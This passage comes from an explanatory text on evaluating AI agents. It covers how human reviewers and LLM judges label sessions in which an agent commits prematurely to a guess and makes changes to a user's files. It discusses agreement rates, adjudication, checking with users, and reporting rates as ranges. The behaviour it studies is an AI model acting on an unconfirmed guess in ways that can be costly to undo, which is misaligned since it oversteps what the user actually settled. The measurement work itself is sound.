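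The two reviewers gave the same label to 455 of the 500 sessions (91%), but in 430 of those neither saw a problem. Of the 70 sessions that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only 25 (36%). A study of an uncommon failure should report both percentages.

**Adjudication**, in which reviewers discuss their disagreements or a third person decides, works well when a reviewer has made a mistake, such as missing an earlier message that settled the request. Pinterest compares its judge with the majority vote of three people and sends borderline cases to experts. But if reviewers have seen the same evidence and disagree about whether a question was worth two minutes of the user's time, a majority vote only shows which view was more common in that group, and another group might decide differently. Researchers can test this by giving the same sessions to a second group. They should also keep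 the original labels so that readers can see how much the discussion changed.

**Asking the original user** can help settle disputes about how likely a wrong guess was. Suppose reviewers disagree about 200 sessions, and the users say the agent guessed wrong in 60 of them. That 30% error rate is far above the 6.7% break-even point in the earlier example, so the reviewers who wanted the agent to ask were right on average. If the agent guessed wrong in only 8 sessions (4%), the other reviewers would have the better case. The users' answers can't settle every individual session, because a reasonable guess can still turn out wrong.

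Where reviewers still disagree, it is most honest to report a range. In the example, counting only the 25 sessions that both reviewers flagged gives a corrected rate of 4%, and counting all 70 that either flagged gives 13%. The range is more informative if each end has an explicit definition. For instance, the lower end could count only actions that take more than half an hour to undo, and the upper end could count any change to the user's files. Each definition needs its own human labels and confidence interval, because a judge may be accurate under one definition and inaccurate under another.

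*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that expert ratings remain the standard for questions that involve value judgments, such as safety. A judge model can apply one of the definitions consistently to thousands of sessions, but that consistency doesn't show that the definition is right. Counts that vary widely between definitions can still support a useful comparison. If one agent commits prematurely in 4% to 13% of sessions and another in 2% to 6%, and the second does better under every definition, people can agree that it is better even if they disagree about how often either agent fails.
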